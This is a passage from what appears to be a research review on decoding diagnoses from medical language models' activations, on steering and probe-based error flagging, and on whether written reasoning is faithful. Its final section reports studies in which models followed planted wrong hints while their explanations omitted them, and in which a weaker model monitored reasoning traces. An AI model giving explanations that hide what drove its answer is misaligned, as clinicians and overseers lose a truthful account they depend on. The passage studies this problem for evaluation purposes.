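Raw probe outputs are also poorly calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the outputs of probes that flag wrong medical answers differed from the observed frequencies by 0.34 on average, while researchers usually want a difference below 0.05. Refitting the outputs on separate cases, a method called Platt scaling, reduced the difference to 0.135. In one model, the best cutoff for raising a flag ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of writing, so a hospital could not choose a cutoff using textbook prose and keep it for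 ward notes.

### Organ systems in discharge summaries

Vaidyanathan and colleagues published the discharge-summary experiment in October 2026. The summaries come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records in which trained coders assigned diagnosis codes to each stay. The principal code falls in one of 17 chapters of the ICD-9 classification, such as diseases of the circulatory system. The existing codes thus provide expert labels without further annotation. The team built its directions on half of the patients and tested them on the other half, in eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

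The best single feature for a chapter separated that chapter's summaries from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in Gemma. A logistic probe on all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. One feature therefore often captures most of what a probe can find, and it is much easier to inspect than a probe's thousands of weights.

To find out what the features respond to, the researchers tested the ten best for each chapter on other texts. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction", activated 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten on average, while summaries from the neighbouring chapter activated only 0.3 to 0.6. The researchers conclude that the features respond to the clinical story more than to the name of a disease. But a neighbouring chapter's summary also lacks the right disease names, so a better test would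 be to use the original summary with the diagnosis deleted.

The Qwen directions also worked on text from a collection of patients' questions, though less well, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.82. Patients who send in questions often have no final diagnosis, so this decoding result is probably the most relevant to unstated hypotheses.

The chapters were almost as easy to decode from the earliest layers as from later ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a sign of one reusable circuit running through the whole network. A simpler explanation is that individual words reveal the chapter. The earliest layers have barely begun to combine words, and a note that mentions creatinine and dialysis is very likely about the kidneys. The study's controls don't include a classifier that sees only the words.

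### Steering toward a chapter

To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers asked them to name each summary's chapter by answering with a letter from A to Q. Just before the answer, they added the direction for the correct chapter to the activations. They chose the best layer and strength on one half of the summaries and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter on the other half. Four controls each changed one part of the procedure:

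- Shuffled labels: build the direction from arbitrary groups of notes.
- Wrong chapter: add the direction for a different chapter.
- Random direction: add a random vector of the same length.
- Answer letter: push the activations straight toward the correct letter, bypassing any medical content.

Pushing toward the letter did not reproduce the effect, and pushing in random directions generally had a much smaller effect or caused harm. The table shows results for all eleven models, with "pt" and "it" marking versions before and after training to follow instructions.

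| Model | Probability of correct letter before steering | Change with steering | Change minus the effect of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.465 | +0.052 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
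| Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 0.321 | +0.002 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The researchers describe the effect as positive on all eleven models. That is true of the third column, but the change is close to zero on several Gemma models, and for two of them the confidence interval includes zero. The last column can also be misleading, since Gemma-3-27B-pt scores +0.033 almost entirely because random directions did damage, while the correct direction hardly helped. The evidence that models use these directions is therefore fairly good for Qwen and weak for Gemma.

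The prompt also mismatched chapter names and code ranges from the seventh chapter on. For example, it labelled 390–459, the ICD-9 range for the circulatory system, "Diseases of the Sense Organs". A model that recognised a heart attack could therefore have reasonably chosen either of two letters. This probably added noise to every probability in the table, but it does not explain why the correct direction beat random ones in the Qwen models.

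How easily a chapter could be read at a layer poorly predicted how well steering worked there. In Qwen3-8B-Base, going from the weakest to the strongest injection changed the probability of the correct letter by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others, although the chapter was about equally readable at both. The effect also depended on which direction was used for steering. In a direct comparison on the same model, the autoencoder direction raised the probability by up to 0.038, while the plain difference of means raised it by at most 0.003.

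II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of summaries and was right 6.2% of the time, but its activations separated the chapters more strongly than any other model's did. In a separate test, steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135. These results resemble those for the X-ray models that always answered "no", except that here anyone could have found the diagnosis by reading the summary.

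The researchers also steered three models toward each case's true chapter while the models wrote a diagnosis in their own words. This gave 1.1 to 2.3 more correct chapters per 100 summaries. Steering in random directions did not help, and steering toward the wrong chapter made the results worse. The researchers justified using the true chapter on the grounds that a hospital usually knows which department is treating the patient. But an emergency department would not know the right chapter for the young man with chest pain, because a strained muscle would be an injury, a clot a circulatory disease and a collapsed lung a respiratory one.

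### What two raters preferred

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the readings predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered 41 questions about muscles, bones and joints from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations. It answered each question once with no assigned role, once as a specialist in the right field, and once as a specialist in another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which role had produced each one.

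Before seeing any ratings, the team recorded a prediction for every pair. The raters would prefer the answer with the higher "dominance", which is the average activation along the musculoskeletal direction $c^*$ minus the average over all 17 chapters:

$$\mathrm{dom} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathrm{proj}_t(c^*) - \frac{1}{17}\sum_{c}\mathrm{proj}_t(c)\Big)$$

The team excluded three cases in which the raters had complained about invented references, and set aside 34 ties. The prediction matched 56% of the remaining 194 judgements, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It matched 66% of the half with the larger gaps in dominance, and 76% (38 of 50) of the quarter with the largest gaps.

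The rise is interesting, but the 50 judgements are not independent, because they come from two people rating the same few dozen cases. The direction may also measure little more than whether an answer stays on topic, and counting orthopaedic words might have worked just as well. When given the wrong specialty, the model brought up blood diseases in answers about backs and knees, and the raters clearly preferred the answers it wrote without a role. When they compared the no-role answers with those it wrote as the right specialist, the prediction matched only 48% of their judgements.

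### Summaries that contain the answer

The prompt in the chapter experiment included the whole summary, with its "Discharge Diagnosis" section. When a model's circulatory features respond to "acute myocardial infarction", the model has recognised a term in its prompt, which is different from representing a hypothesis that nobody has written down. Deleting that section would not solve this, because the rest of the summary describes the tests and treatments that followed from the diagnosis. Mu and Chen warn that clinical models also pick up on templates, section headers and separators, which reflect how a hospital writes its notes.

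Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, predicted deaths in hospital from the activations of a small model that reads coded health records. With the full stay, sparse autoencoder features reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MIMIC-IV, but the end of a stay can include orders for comfort care, which suggest that the patient is about to die. With only the first 48 hours, the features reached 0.836, and counting the events in the record did better, at 0.864. The full activations did best, at 0.914, so they contained useful information beyond the counts.

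Chapters are also too coarse for a differential diagnosis. Pneumonia, an inflamed lung lining and a collapsed lung all belong to the respiratory chapter, so even correctly identifying the chapter would not help a doctor decide whether the young man needs antibiotics or a chest drain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose chapters partly because they doubted that the models' activations would separate the thousands of specific codes. Each summary had one principal code, so the study did not test whether a model represents two rival diagnoses at once.

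### When word counts do better

A model might also represent how strong the evidence for a medical claim is without saying so. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this on 22 open models with 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources. Of these claims, 20,611 had one of four grades for the strength of their evidence, from high to very low. A logistic probe recovered the grade in every model, with a median AUROC of 0.718, and picked the right grade for about 47% of claims. When asked directly, the models gave the right grade for only 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and six of the 22 gave no usable grades.

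A classifier that only counted words and word fragments, with no language model involved, reached an AUROC of 0.789, and adding the activations to it did not help for any model. The probe may therefore have detected patterns in vocabulary rather than medical information that the models held but could not express. The probe had passed the standard control, with a median AUROC of 0.448 on shuffled labels, but word counts would pass it too. Shuffling shows that a probe has found a real pattern in the labels, but not whether the pattern comes from medical meaning or vocabulary.

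The pattern was also largely specific to particular sources. When the probe was trained on two grading systems and tested on claims from a third, its AUROC fell to 0.520. On unfamiliar clinical topics, the median AUROC was 0.580, and results for individual topics ranged from worse than chance to perfect, apparently because some topics came almost entirely from one source. Steering along the grade direction changed the models' stated certainty no more than steering in a random direction.

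The comparison with the models' stated grades also favours the probe, which was trained on 14,425 labelled claims, while the models saw at most eight examples. For nearly all the graded claims, "moderate", "low" and "very low" meant the top, middle and bottom band of trials in that collection, which no model could have known. The probe could still flag weakly supported claims with an AUROC of 0.692, but Tayebi Arasteh adds that a simple text classifier does about as well.

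In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) gave three open models pairs of prompts that repeat the same diagnostic evidence word for word and change only the question about cause. A probe identified whether the evidence supported, challenged or failed to address the question better than all the text classifiers they tried. Because the evidence was identical within each pair, favourable wording alone could not reveal the answer.

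### Features that do not come back

An auditor who relies on one feature should know whether it would appear again if someone retrained the autoencoder. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs three times from different random starting points, and only 21% of the features recurred. The strongest single predictor of death was a feature that responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a raised white cell count. By the study's average, a feature like this has about a one in five chance of recurring. Their model has 14.5 million parameters, far fewer than a clinical chatbot, but they cite a figure of only 30% for large language models.

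Directions that combine many features are more stable across autoencoders than single features are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on II-Medical-8B, and its chapter directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with the earlier ones, where 1 means identical. This similarity is partly expected, because both sets approximate the same differences of means. That stability may be enough for a monitor, but an expert who tells a court that a particular "clot" feature was active should preserve the exact autoencoder and check whether a newly trained one finds the same thing.

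### A study of rival diagnoses

No published study appears to have decoded several rival diseases from cases whose text leaves out the diagnosis. The triage study by Basu and colleagues separates dangerous cases from harmless ones without naming the disease. Kale and Bajwa's X-ray study comes closest, but it examined one disease at a time. *MedProb* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a probe gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question about a brain scan while the model answered wrongly. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) copied one layer's output from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer moved between two rival diseases, such as angina and pneumonia. They wanted to find which layers matter, so they did not read hypotheses from patients' cases.

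A study that could settle the question would use notes from the first hours of care, before anyone had named or treated the disease, for patients whose diagnosis later tests confirmed. Researchers would remove clues to the diagnosis, such as mentions of blood thinners or chest drains. A first attempt could use a simulated dataset. *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023) used DDXPlus, which has 49 diagnoses and 223 types of evidence. Each case would also need a list of plausible alternative diagnoses. For *Green Shielding* (2026), two clinicians independently marked which diagnoses to add to or remove from a reference list, and the same procedure would work here.

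The labels need more thought than they usually get, because a probe trained on confirmed diagnoses learns to detect the disease the patient has, whereas an unstated hypothesis is a disease the model considers, rightly or wrongly. If the model suspects a clot in a man with a strained muscle, even a perfect probe for confirmed diagnoses would miss that suspicion. To read the model's own hypotheses, researchers could ask it for a full differential in one run, use that list as the labels, and apply the probe to a separate run in which the model gives only its ordinary answer. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) uses a prompt that would suit the first run. The model must list one to five diagnoses with confidences, based only on the evidence available so far, and the prompt supplies no disease names.

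The same prompt also lets us compare the probes with simply asking the model. The probes should outperform the model's own answers, as well as predictions from word counts and from a second model that reads the note. Using pairs of notes that differ in one decisive finding would make it harder for the probes to rely on shortcuts. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) observes that some clinical datasets already contain such pairs, but that benchmarks have not scored them as pairs. The score should measure how often, within each patient, the probes rank a disease on the clinicians' list above one that is not on it.

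The final test should use notes from another hospital. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changing the writing style lowered the probes' AUROC by about 0.10, with clinical shorthand the hardest style, and moving to a different collection of exam questions reduced it by 0.12 or 0.21. A suppression test, with random directions as a control, would then show whether the model uses the diagnoses.

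These experiments need many patients. At the 3% rate in the chest-pain example, it takes about 3,300 men to find 100 with a collapsed lung. If the probe missed 10 of those 100, its true miss rate could still be between about 6% and 17%.

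## Attempts to correct or flag errors from internal readings

Suppose a probe finds signs of a collapsed lung in the model's activations, but the model answers "muscle strain". The software could edit the activations until the answer changes, or leave the answer alone and send the case to a doctor. Automatic correction works only if the edit changes the answer in the right way, and every correct answer it spoils could harm a patient. Mistaken flags are less serious, because a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. Researchers have tried both approaches on medical questions, and correction has had worse results.

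### Four ways to correct a triage answer

Basu and colleagues published the most direct test in March 2026. They gave two open models 400 short patient messages and notes and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had labelled 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. The hazards ranged from anaphylaxis and overdoses to privacy problems. A keyword search classified the models' free-text replies, and by this measure Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 hazards (45%) and Steerling-8B caught 51 (35%). Yet a probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

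The team tried four ways of turning such information into better answers:

- Concept steering: Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The team set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to chosen values.
- Sparse autoencoder steering: the team trained an autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and held 20 hazard-related features at their average level in correctly detected hazards.
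- Activation patching: at layer 22 of Qwen, the team added a direction that runs from the average missed hazard to the average detected one.
- Separator vector: the team added the same kind of direction at layer 23.

The last two methods are nearly the same. Both change the activations $h$ at the last token to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{detected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{detected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

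where $\alpha$ is the strength. The table shows the main result for each method.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Same edit with random concepts, features or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 26 fixed, 29 broken |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 broken |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | not reported |
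| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | not completed |

Concept steering seems only to have disturbed the model. The result in the table came from switching off the hazard concepts, which should have made the model miss more hazards. Switching off random concepts fixed even more errors.

The zeros for the autoencoder are harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but a software fault that kept the edit from reaching the model would have produced the same result. The team does not report testing the method on a behaviour known to respond to steering.

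The separator vector did best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144. The direction itself probably mattered, because at strength 5 it gained a net 10 detections while a random direction lost a net 6. At strength 1, however, it corrected five misses and caused five new ones, no better than random. The team built and tested the vector on the same hazards, and they report no steered results for the benign cases. A model that told everyone to call a doctor would fix every missed hazard, so the gain means little without the number of new false alarms.

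About half of Qwen's 79 misses may be errors in the keyword search used to score its answers. The keyword list contained "call your doctor", but Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%, which leaves 39 misses. Basu and colleagues argue that the search's errors do not bias the steering results, because they used the same search to score answers before and after steering. But if steering only changed "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor", that would have counted as a correction.

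### Physician-written cases and real messages

The AUROC of 0.982 may be confounded by the source of the cases. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from vignettes written by a physician, while 188 of the 256 benign cases came from real messages to a Medicaid programme. A rule based only on source, which labelled every physician-written case a hazard, would catch 92% of hazards and clear 73% of benign cases. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two figures, about 0.83.

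The paper reports the models' answers separately for each source. Qwen caught 47% of the physician-written hazards and 3 of the 12 real ones. The paper does not report the probe's AUROC for each source, but the published figures imply a lower limit for the physician-written cases. There are 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe misranked roughly 680 of them. Even if every error fell among the 8,976 pairs in which both cases are physician-written, the AUROC for those pairs would still be about 0.92. Differences between the sources therefore cannot explain most of the probe's success on the physician-written vignettes.

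For the real messages the same calculation guarantees only about 0.70, because they supply just 2,256 pairs. These are the cases that most resemble actual use. (Both limits are approximate, since the team used cross-validation and may have averaged the AUROC over five parts of the data.)

Vocabulary could also explain much of the result, as in the organ-system experiment. The probe reached 0.96 at the first layer using activations averaged over the whole text, which is close to counting words. The study has no word-count classifier for comparison, and such a classifier beat the probe in the experiment on the strength of medical evidence. Mendi and Bent (2026) warn of the same problem outside medicine. In *Why2Speak*, a study of when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, they found that clues in the text and uneven class sizes can mislead probe analyses.

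### Errors on questions the model usually gets right

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, chose a failure that ought to be easy to correct. The open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, with some randomness in its word choice. When the model got a question right at least six times, Liu labelled its long wrong answers to that question "overthinking". These made up 31% of all wrong answers. The name is a little misleading because "long" meant more than 200 tokens, and over 99% of all wrong answers were that long. In practice, the label covers errors on questions that the model usually gets right.

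A probe on the last token of the answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking errors, so the signal is real but weak. A separate probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed steering on 1,273 new questions. These included adding the difference between average correct and incorrect activations, adding the probe's own direction, and steering several layers at once. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering against the specific type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). One test of this size could easily miss a two-point gain. Getting 29 such results makes a useful gain unlikely, though the tests are not independent because they share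 questions and many of the steering directions.

The edits did affect the model, since 38 to 56% of its answers changed in the three conditions that Liu examined closely. The same code also made the model refuse 9 of 50 borderline requests instead of 4, a kind of check that the autoencoder experiment lacked.

Two other methods did improve accuracy. A small trained network that could edit the activations differently in each case raised it by 2.8 points, fixing 140 answers and breaking 104. Taking the most common of ten answers raised it by 7.4 points. This method requires ten times the computation but no access to the model's internals.

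### Why steering can fail where a probe succeeds

Liu proposes that the failure signal shares directions with the computation that the task needs. To measure the overlap, Liu took the direction $v$ from overthinking errors to correct answers, and the average $\bar{v}$ of such directions for three kinds of error. The specificity is the share of $v$ that does not lie along $\bar{v}$:

$$s = \frac{\lVert v - \mathrm{proj}_{\bar{v}}\,v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

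The fraction of the direction specific to overthinking was 0.119, so 88% was common to all the errors. Steering the model along the common direction on every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Deleting the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting ten random directions, on a smaller set of questions, had almost no effect on average.

Suppose one direction in the activations grows stronger whenever the model compares several diseases. Errors are more common in such cases, so a probe can use the direction to predict them. But steering against the direction would also weaken the comparisons that lead to the right answer in other cases.

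Liu acknowledges that the direction may instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning, which would explain the results equally well. The comparison with refusal, which did respond to steering and had a specificity of 0.999, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average $\bar{v}$ included overthinking but not refusal, and unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. When Liu added refusal to the average, the specificities moved closer together, to 0.335 for overthinking and 0.851 for refusal.

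Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, identify a more general difficulty. They compared a whole family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, $\Sigma$ describes how much cases vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a large $\lambda$, the direction is simply the difference of means. With a small one, it gives less weight to whatever varies widely within a group, which helps a probe separate the groups.

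In a made-up example with two numbers, the first averages 2 higher in detected hazards than in missed ones, with a variance of 16. The second averages only 1 higher, with a variance of 0.25. With $\lambda = 0$, the probe's weights are 2/16 = 0.125 and 1/0.25 = 4, so it relies almost entirely on the second number. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore barely change the first number, even though the groups' averages differ more there.

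Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. This is a good reason not to steer with a probe's weights, but it cannot explain the weak results above, because Basu's team and Liu also tried differences of means.

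Correction has partly worked on chest X-ray reports. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, also used sparse autoencoders, but they chose features by their effect on clinical errors. They switched off about 500 candidate features one at a time, had the model rewrite reports, and counted the errors with an automatic grader. They then suppressed the features whose removal had reduced errors and strengthened those whose removal had increased them.

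On new reports, a combined quality score out of 100 rose from 31.5 to 33.2 in one model, from 33.3 to 35.7 in another and from 25.0 to 29.2 in a third. These gains are modest, as were those from steering models toward the right organ system in discharge summaries, and no radiologist judged the reports. The harmful features differed between models, so a hospital that changed its model would have to repeat the search. Still, testing what each feature does seems a better way to choose features than checking which are more active in hazardous cases.

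### Leaving the answer to a person

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that readings of a model's internals should be judged by the decisions they make possible. These include changing the model's output, but a reading can also help people decide when to trust an answer, override it or pass the case to someone else. By this definition, an alarm that makes a doctor look again is actionable even if steering fails. Basu and colleagues propose the same use for their probe, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. But Orgad and colleagues also argue that a method should beat simple alternatives such as prompting, and that researchers should test it with people if it is meant to help them.

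In Liu's data, a probe trained to recognise correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.610 on the 1,273 test questions, down from 0.716 on held-out answers to the training questions. The best of five simple uncertainty measures from a single run reached 0.569. Asking the model for its confidence gave 0.635, though the changed prompt also lowered the model's accuracy. Agreement among ten answers gave 0.804.

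Selective abstention means withholding the answers with the lowest scores. Withholding the 40% of answers that Liu's probe scored lowest raised accuracy from about 67% on all answers to 72.3% on the rest. For every 100 questions, this cut the wrong answers delivered from 33 to about 17. But about 23 of the 40 withheld answers were right, and withholding 40 at random would have removed 13 of the wrong ones.

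In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better signal by fine-tuning the model so that its activations predict whether its answer is correct. On medical exam questions, a probe at the end of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.83, which was 0.12 higher than without fine-tuning. The system flagged 8.7% of questions for human review, and these included 32% of its wrong answers. About 14 answers in 100 were wrong, so roughly half of the flagged answers needed correcting. That is a reasonable workload for a reviewer, but no reviewer took part, and about 10 wrong answers per 100 questions were not flagged. The comparison also left out agreement among repeated answers, the best signal in Liu's study.

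A probe that read the model's activations before the model began to answer reached only 0.63. Liu also found that overthinking was barely detectable at the end of the question, with a balanced accuracy of 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. So on medical questions, a monitor probably has to wait until the model has written its answer.

By then, the answer itself offers plenty of evidence. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what activations $H$ add to a baseline $S$ that combines the question, the text of the answer, word probabilities and agreement among repeated answers:

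$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S)$$

On cybersecurity questions, the gain for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.004 when it had to recall the official codes for security weaknesses and attack techniques, and 0.039 on multiple choice. Probes used alone did better on the recall task than on multiple choice, but most recall errors were already detectable from the codes in the answer. A hospital choosing a monitor should ask for the gain as well as the probe's own AUROC.

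Some systems combine review and correction. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical version that monitors activations as the model writes and intervenes only where it detects risk. Another approach steers the model toward admitting ignorance. When Sadeghi and Becker did this on general-knowledge questions, the model declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where its wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Checking whether repeated answers agree would also miss these consistent errors. Doctors probably need the most help with them, since nothing in the answer suggests doubt.

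### How many alarms would be right

The share of correct alarms again depends on how common the hazards are. As an illustration, take a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1,000 patient messages:

| | 6% of messages hazardous | 1% of messages hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 60 | 10 |
| Hazards flagged | 54 | 9 |
| Benign messages flagged | 47 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 53% | 15% |

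The 6% matches the rate among real messages in the triage study, where 12 of 200 were hazardous. Using the original keyword search, Qwen would catch about 27 of the 60 hazards without steering and about 33 with the best steering result. The illustrative monitor would send 54 of the hazards to a reviewer, along with 47 messages that didn't need checking. These figures don't show whether reviewers would still read each alarm carefully by the end of the day.

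The second column may be closer to how a hospital would use the alarm. An alarm adds nothing when the model's answer already warns about the hazard, so the hospital would want it to sound only when the answer is reassuring. If the model catches 73% of hazards, as Qwen did under the refined search, it misses only about 16 per 1,000 messages.

At such low rates, specificity matters more than sensitivity. If 1% of messages are hazardous, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are correct only from 15% to 17%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% increases it to 48%. A hospital needs thousands of ordinary messages to estimate specificity that precisely, and it probably has them, but confirmed hazards are much harder to collect. If a probe caught 11 of the 12 real hazards in the triage study, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%.

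## Tests of whether written reasoning reveals the diagnoses considered

A doctor who wants to know whether a model considered a collapsed lung can ask it for a full differential, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But written reasoning is a good guide only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer.

Medical researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning is an account of how it decides. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, classified 1,000 recent papers that use written reasoning. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on it in this way. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning: the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, they include every factor that was critical, and they follow sound rules of inference.

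These conditions don't require the reasoning to mention everything the model represented. Suppose "collapsed lung" was present in the activations for the young man with chest pain but had no effect on the answer "muscle strain". The reasoning could leave it out and still be faithful. If the hypothesis did affect the answer, perhaps by making the model recommend an X-ray, leaving it out would make the reasoning incomplete. The doctor would want to hear about a possible collapsed lung in both cases, so even faithful reasoning might leave out something she needs to know.

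### Removing what the model cites

One test of faithfulness removes something the model cites and checks whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) applied this test to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

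One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells that contain large pockets of microbes. He has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The first reasoning step quoted "recurrent bacterial infections", so the researchers blacked out those words. But the question's next sentence still mentions his hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the hair and blood cells point to the same disease. These remaining clues justify keeping the same answer, even though the model may well have used the infections the first time.

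Only 10 to 12% of removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and took this as a further sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the two rates have different bases. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. Removals spoiled the right answers 5% of the time and corrected the wrong ones 31% of the time, so per 100 questions, about five answers were spoiled and two or three corrected. Accuracy fell slightly in all three models, as one would expect if the removed words helped somewhat.

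In September, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied a similar test to six other models and 150 questions from the same collection. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. The faithfulness score is

$$\mathrm{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

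Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosomal disorder. Removing the facial abnormalities from the case did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of five removals changed the answer, for a score of 0.60. One of those three was the removal of "DiGeorge syndrome", but that is the model's own conclusion and does not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

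The average score was 0.233, with 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this difference the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often find the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible medical language. That may happen, but easy questions would produce the same pattern, because a textbook case contains several clues to the same disease and a competent doctor would also keep the diagnosis after losing one.

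Wrong answers are also less stable. Scores were lower where a model gave the same answer on repeated runs (a rank correlation of −0.466), so some of the changes after a removal may have happened anyway. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) put the same questions to a small open model again, with nothing altered, and 20.5% of its correct answers became wrong. Neither removal study subtracts such chance changes from its scores.

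### Planting a wrong answer

In a hint test, researchers add a misleading hint so that they know what changed the model's answer. For the boy with silver hair, Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that the correct answer was B, a different inherited immune disorder. If the model's answer switches to B and its explanation includes the boy's infections but not the hint, the explanation omits the reason for the switch.

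| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

This is much stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations than the removal tests. The models had only two to four sentences for their reasoning, which may have made them less likely to mention the hint. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

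Those explanations were part of the visible response. Many models also write a longer reasoning trace first, and Linzmayer and Elhadad compared traces with visible responses in a study published in September. They tested GPT-5.4, whose trace OpenAI withholds, and two open models, R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, on 8,627 medical questions. They presented each question with a false clinical claim supporting a wrong answer, and separately with an unsupported assertion that the wrong answer was correct. In one psychiatric case, the false claim was that new guidelines had shortened the duration required for a diagnosis of mania to five days.

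The bare assertion misled all three models more often than the false claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% of the time after a false claim, compared with 5% when neither was present. The assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to a clinical authority and by 4 points when it was attributed to the patient.

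On a subset of 1,153 questions, the open models did not mention the planted text in 2 to 19% of their traces. The three models did not mention it in 10 to 93% of their visible responses, depending on the model and the type of text, so a hospital that sees only the responses would miss many of the mentions in the traces.

The researchers also had a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for misled answers, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of normal ones. It caught 46% of the misled answers from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, and 78% once its instructions described the typical signs. It never caught more than 32% from the visible responses. The 78% figure is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the description using the same data they tested it on.

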